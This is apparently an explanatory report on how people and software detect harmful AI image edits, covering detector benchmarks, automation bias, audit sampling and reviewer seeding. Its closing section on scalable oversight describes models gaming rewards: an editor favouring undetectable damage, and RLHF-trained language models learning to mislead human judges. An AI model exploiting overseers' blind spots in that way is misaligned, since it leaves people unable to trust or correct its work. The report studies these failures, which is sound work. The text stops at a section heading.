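Some detectors look for statistical traces left by image generators. AI-made pictures differ slightly in fine texture from camera photos, and a neural network trained on many real and generated pictures can learn the difference even where people can't see it.

Many localizers look for a patch that doesn't match its surroundings. A camera leaves a faint pattern of noise across the whole photograph, and inpainting replaces that pattern inside the mask. An editor that redraws the whole picture may instead leave the same signature everywhere, as *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) explains, so these localizers would have no mismatched patch to find.

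Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, can also judge an image by what it depicts. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Moonshot's Kimi K3 flagged it as fake, citing the irregular letters and flames and the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it as real because the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire.

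### Small edits and detectors built for whole pictures

Pandolfini and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on wholly synthetic pictures can recognise local edits. They ran three detectors on 337,272 inpainted pictures and 30,620 real ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random edited picture a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, as it would for a person choosing which of two pictures was edited.

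All three detectors performed close to chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and much better when it covered more than 20%. The best, DINOv3, matched its performance on fully synthetic pictures only when the edit covered about 65%. The software resizes each picture to a fixed size before analyzing it, which probably removes much of the evidence that a small edit leaves.

DINOv3 scored 0.86, 0.69 and 0.52 on the three collections of edits, which correspond to d′ values of about 1.5, 0.7 and 0.1. In the experiments described earlier, people who judged single pictures mostly had a d′ between 0.5 and 0.9, though they saw different edits.

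The detectors seem to do badly on newer editors, but part of the gap comes from the size of the edits. DINOv3 scored 0.88 on edits by LaMa, an older inpainting model, which covered an average of 56% of the picture. It scored only 0.41 to 0.45 on edits by FLUX.1, which covered an average of 5.5%. Size can't explain the whole gap, because DINOv3 scored between 0.92 and 0.96 when Stable Diffusion models redrew an entire picture to make a similarly small edit. Those models presumably left traces all over the picture, while FLUX.1 seems to leave fewer traces that these detectors recognise.

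Nebioglu and colleagues also found that detectors rely heavily on side effects that editing leaves across the whole picture, so software, like people, will lose a clue as editing tools become more precise.

### Matched plausible and implausible edits

The best test of whether an edit's plausibility affects AI checkers is the Plausible–Anomalous Paired Edits benchmark, which *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* introduced in November 2026. It uses pairs of edits meant to differ in plausibility and as little else as possible.

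The researchers began with 6,500 photographs. For each one, a language model picked an object and wrote two instructions for replacing it. One replacement suited the scene, while the other broke an expectation in one of six ways, such as a cat with an extra head or a traffic barrier in place of a chair at a formal dining table. Four editing models carried out both instructions with the same settings. Another program estimated the mask of each edit, and the researchers kept a pair only if its two masks overlapped with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. They worked in Chinese and English and produced 47,747 triplets, each containing an original and its two edits.

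Nine public localizers then predicted where each edited picture had changed, without access to the original or the instruction. The researchers averaged each localizer's results over the four editors, separately for three sources of photographs (COCO, ImageNet and Places). In 26 of the 27 resulting comparisons, the localizer did worse on the plausible edits.

| Localizer and photographs | IoU, plausible edits | IoU, implausible edits |
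|---|---|---|
| FMAE, ImageNet | 0.273 | 0.288 |
| ForgeryTalker, ImageNet | 0.194 | 0.238 |
| ObjectFormer, COCO | 0.186 | 0.221 |
| TruFor, Places | 0.105 | 0.156 |
| SIDA-7B, COCO | 0.028 | 0.045 |
| CAT-Net, COCO (the exception) | 0.054 | 0.051 |

The low scores in both columns matter more to a reviewer than the gap between them. The highest average in the study is 0.288, so even on implausible edits, the tools did worse on average than a right-sized box placed half its width off target, which would score 0.33. Some individual scores were higher. In one pair, ObjectFormer scored 0.876 on the implausible edit and 0.446 on the plausible one.

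The gap does seem to come from plausibility rather than the size of the edits. Plausible and implausible edits changed the pixels by nearly the same amount on average (0.264 and 0.269, on a scale from 0 to 1). Plausible edits still scored lower in 25 of 27 comparisons when the researchers kept only pairs with closely matched pixel changes, and in 26 of 27 when they matched the area of the edits instead.

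The editors' failures provide even better evidence. Three experts looked at 500 pairs and found the intended absurdity visible in only 372. All nine localizers did better on the implausible edit in those pairs, while only three did in the other 128, where the editor had received an absurd instruction but the result didn't show it. So the localizers respond to something visibly wrong in the picture, and the wording of the instruction can't explain the gap.

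Localizers can also flag unedited photographs of unusual scenes. The researchers collected 500 genuine photographs that look odd because of perspective or overlapping objects. The least sensitive localizer marked something in 1.8% of them, and the most sensitive did so in all of them. A tool that marks every odd photograph may also mark every ordinary one, so the oddness may not have caused the false alarms.

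The benchmark covers only replacements, so it provides little evidence about smoothed skin or removed objects. Software also drew the reference masks, though the experts rated them about 4.6 out of 5 on average.

### When people and software miss the same edits

People share this weakness, as Deng's eye-tracking study found, which makes a combined review less safe than the separate miss rates suggest.

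Suppose a reviewer and a checker each miss 40% of harmful edits. If their errors are independent, both miss 16%. Now suppose that half the edits are plausible, and that the reviewer and the checker each miss 60% of those and 20% of the others. Each still misses 40% overall, but together they miss 36% of the plausible edits and 4% of the implausible ones, or 20% of the total. In general,

share missed by both = reviewer's miss rate × checker's miss rate + covariance

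where the covariance measures how far the two find the same pictures difficult. In this example it is 0.04. If they missed exactly the same edits, the checker would add nothing and 40% would get through.

Some direct evidence suggests that people and AI models struggle with the same pictures. In Giakoumoglou and colleagues' experiment, people did far worse on the edits that had deceived GPT-4o than on the others. A reviewer who relied on GPT-4o would therefore get the least help with the edits they were most likely to miss.

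Different kinds of software also tend to miss the same images. Yu and colleagues tested ten purpose-built detectors, six vision-language models specialised in forensics and eight general-purpose ones on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online. Here, a group misses an image if at least three quarters of its members classify it as real. By that measure, the purpose-built detectors missed 314 images, the forensic models missed 217 and the general-purpose models missed 220. If the groups' errors had been independent, all three would have missed about 42 images in common, but they missed 96.

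Combining tools still catches some images that one tool misses. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash caught 45 of the 94 images that every purpose-built detector had missed. But a second tool also adds false alarms. Yu and colleagues paired each purpose-built detector with each general-purpose model and flagged an image if either did. They averaged each pair's accuracy on AI images with its accuracy on real ones, and only 35 of the 80 pairs scored higher than the general-purpose model alone.

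### Vision-language models as checkers

In 2025, general-purpose models could often detect that a picture had been edited but not identify what had changed. In *FragFake*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several on pictures in which Google's Gemini had added or replaced an object. GPT-4o correctly classified 81–83% of the pictures as edited or original but named the right object only 45–46% of the time.

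Further training greatly improved Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. At first, it was little better than guessing at telling whether a picture had been edited, and it named the right object about 5% of the time. After training on 3,000 pictures, it was 97–99% accurate at detecting edits and named the object 69–74% of the time. It may partly have learned to recognise traces that Gemini leaves throughout a picture, which would explain why it was better at noticing an edit than at finding it. A tool trained this way could fail on pictures edited with a different model.

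In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a similar model to find the edit. During training, the model wrote several answers for each picture, each with its reasoning and a box around the suspected edit. The reward rose with the overlap between the box and the real edit. The finished system scored at least 46% higher than each of four rivals on detection accuracy multiplied by average overlap (IoU). However, its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures, so the score probably overstates how well it would do on other pictures.

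The October 2026 results from Yu and colleagues cover newer models. They include 638 real photographs, so we can see the false alarms too. The last column covers 20 edits for which the researchers had the original photograph. For each pair, a model had to flag the edit and accept the original, judging each picture separately.

| Model | AI images flagged | Real photographs flagged | Both pictures correct, of 20 pairs |
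|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.3% | 5.8% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 1 |
| UniGenDet (forensic model) | 45.0% | 9.6% | 5 |
| B-Free (purpose-built detector) | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4 |

Gemini's first two figures give a d′ of about 2.4, far higher than people scored on single pictures in other experiments. But many of these images were wholly synthetic, and some had appeared in published fact-checks that the models may have seen in training. On the 20 pairs, which test edits specifically, even Gemini got fewer than half right. Since it rarely flags real photographs, it probably failed mainly by accepting the edited image as real.

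In one of those pairs, according to a Chinese newspaper, someone removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared. None of the 24 models and detectors judged both versions correctly.

The general-purpose models also relied on clues outside the photograph. For 126 images, Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post, which sometimes contained a caption or an AI generator's watermark. GPT-5.6 Sol's hit rate on these images fell from 62% to 34% after cropping, while most purpose-built detectors improved slightly. A newsroom should therefore show such a model the whole post, and a reviewer who has only the photograph can expect less help.

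These figures may understate what the models can do, because the researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or kept it low where they could. But more reasoning doesn't always help with pictures. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked open models what had changed between an original and an edited picture. Of the 11 models tested with and without an instruction to reason step by step, nine did worse with it. A version of Qwen3-VL trained specifically to reason did well, scoring 78.7%, so the problem may be prompting models to reason when their training hasn't prepared them for it.

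The form of the question also made a large difference. Across the models, Zhou and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65% on multiple-choice questions about the changes but 27.5% when the model had to write a short answer. In almost half of the wrong answers they analysed, the model had treated the two pictures as identical. The lower figure for these models is more relevant to a reviewer looking for unrequested changes, who has no list of options to give the model.

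Stronger models do better when they can compare the pictures, at least with multiple-choice questions. In the test by Wan and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the true difference 89.6% of the time, and 92.8% of the time when the change was to lettering or digits, which is encouraging for catching altered price tags. Added and missing objects were the hardest category, with a best score of 79.6%. Even that score is flattering, because a program that never saw the pictures scored 61.2% on the same category using only the capital letters and punctuation in the answers. GPT-5.4 scored 61.7%, about the same as that program.

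Developers already use such models to grade image editors. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), a survey, describes systems that take the original, the request and the result, and return a score with a written reason. Some of them lower an editor's score for changing too much. Chen and colleagues argue that these models are better suited to listing changes than to giving scores, and state that modern models identify and describe changes reliably. The results on short answers and missing objects suggest that the second claim is too optimistic for small edits.

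### What reviewers do with the checker's answer

Even a good AI checker helps only if people respond sensibly when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own checking, including when the machine flags nothing. The best evidence comes from mammography.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers planted wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40. Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

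An AI checker can also mislead people by failing to mark a harmful change. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied an older computer aid that marked suspicious parts of a mammogram. Twenty readers used the aid, and 19 others read the same cases without it. Among the cancers that the aid had failed to mark, readers with the aid caught 21% and readers without it caught 46%. The researchers had deliberately included many of the aid's failures, so this doesn't show that the aid did harm overall, but it does show the risk that reviewers will overlook an altered face when a localizer marks only the red jacket.

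Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk uses include hiring and many medical devices, so a tool for checking newsletter photographs would probably fall outside the rule. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The timetable may have since changed.

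### Who should look first

AI support can work well in practice despite automation bias. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas in the riskier ones. One radiologist read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

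The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, include the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which the readers had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI-supported method was no worse. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and healthy women were no more likely to be recalled when AI was used.

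MASAI is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, because those experiments measured what happens when the system is wrong, and a good system is seldom wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% after a wrong one. At those rates, they would be right about 77% of the time with a system that is right 95% of the time, but only 56% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. On small local edits, current checkers look more like the second system.

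Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the checker's can limit automation bias. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Answering first therefore helps reviewers stay independent but also makes them more likely to reject good advice, a trade-off that seems worthwhile when the checker is weak.

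Another design uses AI only to sort the images. If a checker flagged 60 of the 100 harmful images in the earlier queue of 10,000, along with 2% of the harmless ones, reviewers who looked only at flagged images would have 258 to check. Almost a quarter of those would be harmful, so reviewers would be less likely to miss harmful edits simply because they are rare. But the other 40 harmful images would go through without human review, and many would be the small, plausible edits that the checker handles worst. MASAI avoided this problem because a radiologist still read every examination, including those with the lowest scores.

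## How many edited images should be audited, and which ones?

A team that audits about 500 randomly chosen images has a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful edit, if 1% of its images are harmful and reviewers flag 60% of those. Measuring how common harmful edits are is much harder. With the same reviewers, a team that audited 1,000 images could barely distinguish a queue with no harmful edits from one in which 9% are harmful.

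### Catching at least one harmful edit

Let p be the prevalence and s the reviewers' hit rate. A randomly chosen image is harmful with probability p, and a reviewer flags a harmful image with probability s, so each audited image produces a catch with probability ps. If the images are independent, the chance that n of them produce no catch is (1 − ps)^n. Therefore

chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

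Setting this to 95% gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps), rounded up, or about 3 / (ps) when ps is small.

| Hit rate | Images to audit at 1% prevalence | Images to audit at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 60% | 498 | 4,992 |
| 30% | 998 | 9,985 |

The formula assumes an infinitely long queue. In a queue of 10,000 images, perfect reviewers would need to check 294 images rather than 299, because each harmless image they check raises the share of harmful ones among those left. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives an exact version for small populations, such as a shipment of 100 salamanders.

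Vets use the same reasoning to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal, so vets settle for a stated level of confidence. If reviewers who catch 60% of harmful edits audit 498 images and find none, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the prevalence is below 1%. Finding one harmful edit doesn't show that the prevalence is above 1%, because the same audit would find at least one 45% of the time even at a prevalence of 0.2%.

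The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. It still works if some edits are harder to spot than others, as long as s is the average for the queue and the team picks individual images at random. But auditing one randomly chosen day could miss a faulty update that altered every portrait on another day. Relying on one reviewer can also make the audit less likely to succeed. If half the reviewers catch 90% of harmful edits and the other half catch 30%, the average is still 60%. But if one randomly chosen reviewer checks all 498 images, the chance of catching at least one harmful edit falls from 95% to about 88%.

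The formula also assumes that someone then resolves every flag correctly, for example by checking the original and the request. If that person wrongly cleared a tenth of the harmful images that were flagged, the audit would need 554 images instead of 498.

### The cost of false alarms

The 60% hit rate came with a 28% false-alarm rate in a laboratory task where people judged single photographs without seeing the originals. Reviewers in a real queue, where harmful edits are rare, would probably flag fewer of both harmful and harmless edits.

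In the earlier queue of 10,000 images, 100 of them harmful, the laboratory rates gave 60 true flags and 2,772 false ones. If each flag took five minutes to resolve, the team would need 236 hours to resolve them all, or almost four hours for each harmful edit it caught. The audit of 498 images is more manageable because it would produce only 141 flags, about three of them true.

Whoever resolves the flags also has to be very accurate. If they confirmed just 1% of the false flags in that audit, they would count one or two harmless edits as harmful, in addition to the three that really were.

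### Estimating how common harmful edits are

A team might hope to save this work by counting the flags and correcting the total for reviewer error. If f is the false-alarm rate, then

flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews how it works and when it fails.

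Suppose reviewers audit 1,000 images at the rates above and flag 283 of them. The estimate is (0.283 − 0.28) / (0.60 − 0.28), or about 1%, which is correct. But the reviewers would have flagged about 280 images if none had been harmful, so the whole estimate rests on three extra flags. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 14. The standard error of the estimate is

√(flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / n) / (s − f) = √(0.283 × 0.717 / 1,000) / 0.32 ≈ 0.045

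and 1.96 times that gives a 95% margin of about ±9 percentage points. That is useless for measuring a 1% problem. About 40% of such audits would even give a negative prevalence. To reduce the margin to half a percentage point, the team would have to audit about 305,000 images.

Even the ±9-point margin is correct only if the team knows its reviewers' hit and false-alarm rates exactly. If the team had estimated those rates from 500 known harmful images and 500 known harmless ones, the margin would be about ±15 points. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos criticise surveys that ignore this extra uncertainty in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020).

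The extra uncertainty can matter more than the size of the audit. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 women without HIV, so testing thousands more women in the main survey would have helped little.

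When reviewers flag harmful and harmless images equally often, s − f is zero and the correction fails. This would have happened with the scientific reviewers who flagged 38.5% of edited images and the same share of authentic ones, because their flag rate would be 38.5% whatever the prevalence.

A single false-alarm rate may not suit the whole queue either. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a paper on faults in industrial machines, assumes false-alarm rates of 5–10% for easy recordings and 15–30% for a group with many hard ones, and corrects each group separately. An image team might need separate rates for receipts and portraits, since people in an earlier experiment called half of the genuine receipts fake.

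### Better review and resolved flags

Resolving the flags improves the estimate much more than auditing more images. If the team correctly resolves all 283 flags from its 1,000 images, it will find about six harmful edits. Dividing by the 60% hit rate gives an estimate of ten harmful edits, or 1% of the images, with a margin of about ±0.8 points instead of ±9. The margin shrinks because the reviewers' false alarms no longer enter the estimate.

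*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) uses a similar approach to count pregnant women in police reports of car crashes. It first selects likely reports, then applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to those, 78% of which are genuine cases. In the full collection, about one report in a thousand is a genuine case, so even a small false-alarm rate would produce more false cases than real ones.

Reviewers who can compare each edit with its original could also do better. No published experiment gives their hit and false-alarm rates for harmful AI edits, so the last two rows of this table are assumptions:

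| Review | Images needed to catch one | True flags in 10,000 | False flags in 10,000 | Flags that are right | Margin from 1,000 unresolved images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image: 60% hits, 28% false alarms | 498 | 60 | 2,772 | 2% | ±8.7 points |
| Paired: 90% hits, 5% false alarms | 332 | 90 | 495 | 15% | ±1.7 points |
| Paired: 90% hits, 1% false alarms | 332 | 90 | 99 | 48% | ±0.9 points |

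Most of the improvement comes from fewer false alarms. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that false alarms matter even more when harm is rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of all flags wrong.

A false-alarm rate of 1% may be optimistic, because people who can see both pictures still disagree about them. In a study by Yosef and colleagues, three people who had passed a qualifying test judged each edit. Their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was above 0.41 for whether the edit was accurate, between 0.21 and 0.40 for how severe its flaws were, and at most 0.20 for whether it looked consistent with the rest of the picture. A written definition of harm would probably raise agreement, but some cases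 would remain a matter of opinion.

Another method has the team resolve only a random part of the audit. The estimate is then

share harmful in the resolved part + λ × (flag rate in the whole audit − flag rate in the resolved part)

where λ depends on how informative the flags are. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) discusses this method and the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI judges. If the flags are nearly worthless, λ can shrink towards zero, leaving an ordinary estimate from the resolved images. The Rogan–Gladen estimate would become wildly unstable in that situation.

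A low flag rate from an AI checker does not justify skipping the audit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in the work of AI agents. The judge flagged nothing in one set of cases, but without separate human checks, that result could not show how high the true defect rate might be.

### Measuring the hit rate with seeded edits

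All these calculations need the hit rate, which can't be measured from an ordinary queue because nobody knows how many harmful edits everyone missed. The team can estimate it by seeding the queue with its own harmful edits, counting how many the reviewers flag, and removing them all before anyone can publish them. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded edits, the hit rate is 60%, give or take about 10 points. With only 20 seeded edits, the margin is about 21 points. Seeding harmless edits as well would give the false-alarm rate.

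Airports have done this for years with a system called threat image projection. It inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags, usually 1–4% of them. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn immediately whether it was an inserted image. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must have extra training.

The best evidence on whether these scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. The paper analysed 1.2 million inserted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted threats had about 1.5 times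 the odds of finding the smuggled item.

However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected smuggled items. Screeners found 79% of those items but a larger share of the inserted threats. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90% shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real threats. Seeded edits are therefore probably better for comparing reviewers or spotting a decline in their performance than for estimating how many real harmful edits reviewers miss. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, similarly proposes tracking reviewers' catch rate over time.

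Scoring individual reviewers takes many seeded edits. At the airport, about 100 inserted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 threats, with more needed in later years, when nearly everyone scored highly and the scores no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. If 3% of a queue were seeded, a reviewer would have to check more than 3,000 images to see 100 seeded edits.

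The high scores might reflect better screeners, but the screeners may also have learned to recognise the stored images. The airport had about 1,000 images in each of its two libraries and replaced at least a tenth of them every year.

Some inserted threats also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag. Screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons.

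A team that seeded its queue with road signs pasted in by hand could make the same mistake. Its reviewers might become good at spotting rough edges but still miss the lightened skin that the team's AI editor produces. The team would do better to collect real failures from its own editor, keep the subtle ones, and add new examples whenever the editor changes. Like practice edits, seeded edits should cover every kind of harm the team worries about.

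Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. If 1% of a queue is harmful and the team seeds another 3%, reviewers see about four times as many harmful edits, which may make them more willing to flag images. If so, the measured hit rate applies only while the seeding continues. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that reviewers may also try harder when they suspect a test, and mention that American clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

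Immediate feedback also carries a risk, because a reviewer who flags an image and learns that it isn't a seeded edit might assume that the image is fine. The airport avoided this by searching the bag whenever a screener raised an alarm and the system had not inserted a threat.

### Random, risk-weighted and two-stage audits

Reviewers spend most of their time on harmless images if the audit is purely random. They can instead weight the audit by risk, checking more of the images that seem likely to do harm, such as portraits, documents and anything an AI checker flags as suspicious.

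Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses risk weighting to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. According to Dobi and colleagues, who work there, each item's weight in the daily sample is

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

An item's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. An AI model then labels the sampled items, and each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the risk score doesn't bias the estimate. In three policy areas, this sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

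Weighting an audit too heavily toward high-risk images can backfire. Suppose a queue of 10,000 images contains 100 harmful edits. A checker puts 2,000 images in a high-risk group, which contains 70 of the harmful edits, and the other 8,000 in a low-risk group, which contains 30. The team has time to audit 500 images, and its reviewers make no mistakes.

| Audited from the high-risk and low-risk groups | Harmful edits found, on average | Margin on the estimated total of 100 |
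|---|---|---|
| 100 and 400 (same proportions as the queue) | 5 | ±85 |
| 250 and 250 | 10 | ±73 |
| 400 and 100 | 14 | ±101 |
| 500 and 0 | 17.5 | No estimate possible |

With the even split, reviewers find twice as many harmful edits as with the proportional sample, and the estimate of the total is more precise. They find even more by auditing 400 high-risk images, but each harmful edit found among the 100 low-risk images then adds 80 to the estimate, so the estimate depends more on chance. Dobi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulation. Moderate weighting narrowed the margin of error by 46%, but very strong weighting made it almost three times as wide as moderate weighting did.

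In the last row, the 30 harmful edits in the low-risk group have no chance of being audited, so reweighting cannot correct for them. The small constant in Pinterest's formula prevents this by giving every item some chance of selection. Teams auditing AI edits have a particular reason to choose a share of images at random, because AI checkers are worst at small, plausible edits and would probably rate many of them as low-risk. A random share can also reveal a kind of failure that is new to the checker.

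In a two-stage audit, a cheap check covers the whole queue, and people examine everything it flags plus a random sample of the rest. The checker in the earlier example flagged 60 of 100 harmful images and 198 harmless ones, leaving 9,742 images, of which 40 (0.4%) are harmful. Reviewers with a 60% hit rate would have to audit 1,215 of these unflagged images for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful edit. If the edits the checker misses are also harder for people to spot, and the hit rate is only 30%, they would have to audit 2,431. A checker that removes more of the obvious cases leaves fewer harmful edits in the rest of the queue, so reviewers need a larger random sample to find what it misses.

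### Is a second reviewer worth it?

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of harmful edits, and whose errors are independent, together catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) if a flag from either one counts. But their combined false-alarm rate rises from 28% to 48%. In the queue of 10,000 images, the second reviewer adds 24 true flags and about 2,000 false ones. If both must flag an image, the false flags fall to 776, but the reviewers catch only 36 of the 100 harmful edits.

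Two reviewers' errors, like those of a person and an AI checker, are seldom fully independent. In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) studied a related question by showing people the same displays twice. When people searched for a clear letter T on a plain grey background, their misses were almost entirely random, so a second look usually found what the first had missed. When the letters were on a noisy background, people tended to miss the same faint ones again.

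Li and colleagues estimate the share of targets that a person can't find. They use the miss rates on the first look (P1) and the second (P2), and the share missed both times (P12).

share that can't be found = (P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

They tested the same person twice, but a team could try the formula on two reviewers who check the same seeded edits. Suppose each misses 40% of the edits, and both miss 25% rather than the 16% expected if their errors were independent. The formula gives 0.09 / 0.45, or 20%. Under this model, no reviewer of the same kind can catch that 20% of the edits, so adding more of them could not raise the hit rate above 80%.

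Adding a second reader can improve detection only slightly, as in breast screening. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, the average share of cancers detected rose from 63.9% to 68.6% when a second radiologist read each mammogram and the two readers discussed any disagreement. If their errors had been independent and a flag from either reader had been enough, the share would have risen to 87%. Some of the missed cancers may have been impossible to see at the time of screening. Two specialists among the eight radiologists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers, so the choice of second reader also mattered.

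A second reader's extra finds can come with many false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, among 99,013 screenings, a second reader found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms. That is more than six false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for the first reader. Discussing disagreements can prevent this increase. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 women, the two readers individually found cancer in 0.68% and 0.63% of the women, and their joint decisions found it in 0.78%. The joint decisions caused false alarms for 2.35% of the women, about the same as the stricter reader alone.

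In a random audit, a second reviewer is usually more useful checking different images from the first. If the team has time for 1,000 reviews and 1% of images contain harmful edits, reviewing 1,000 images once gives a 99.8% chance of catching at least one harmful edit. Reviewing 500 images twice gives a 98.5% chance, even if the two reviewers' errors are independent. Double review makes more sense when the team already checks every image. It also makes sense on a small set of seeded edits, to measure how often both reviewers miss the same ones.

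## What does this imply for human oversight of AI systems?

Developers use people's judgements of an AI system's work to train it, so a mistake that reviewers miss can persist. For example, if nobody notices that an image editor smooths skin, training won't correct it.

Checking AI-edited images for subtle harmful changes is one case of scalable oversight, the wider problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't reliably judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the problem using a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so developers have to rely on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that swept the dirt under the carpet would then score as well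 as one that removed it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) is mainly about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Supervision would have to keep working even when the model has knowledge that its supervisors lack.

Image editing is a convenient test case because experimenters have the original photograph and know exactly where they changed it, yet people still miss many such changes. These changes are also easier to confirm than some other errors. Anyone can see an altered digit once someone points to it, whereas confirming a flaw in a large program may take an expert hours.

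### How missed damage earns a reward

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many outputs, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores can come from people or from a reward model, an AI model that predicts how people would rate an output.

Suppose training can push an editor towards one of two styles. The careful style carries out 80% of requests and never damages the rest of the picture. The bold style carries out 90% of requests but damages 30% of pictures. A reviewer awards one point for a completed request and deducts one point whenever they report damage. If s is the reviewer's hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the expected rewards are

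careful style: 0.80 − f

bold style: 0.90 − 0.30 × s − 0.70 × f

The bold style earns more whenever s − f is less than a third.

| Reviewer | Careful style | Bold style |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (100% hits, no false alarms) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 60% hits, 28% false alarms | 0.520 | 0.524 |
| The same ability, stricter criterion (30% hits, 9% false alarms) | 0.71 | 0.75 |

In the second row, which uses the rates from the single-image experiments, the bold style already wins narrowly. Deducting two points for damage would reverse that result. But no deduction works against damage that reviewers report no more often than they report harmless pictures, because then s equals f. A larger penalty would therefore remove only the damage people can see.

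Something like this has happened with text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that after a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judging its answers to questions made errors 58.5% of the time, up from 42.9%. When they judged computer programs, their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The outputs had become more convincing without becoming more correct. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people far less often, which suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem.

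### Reward models that miss unrequested changes

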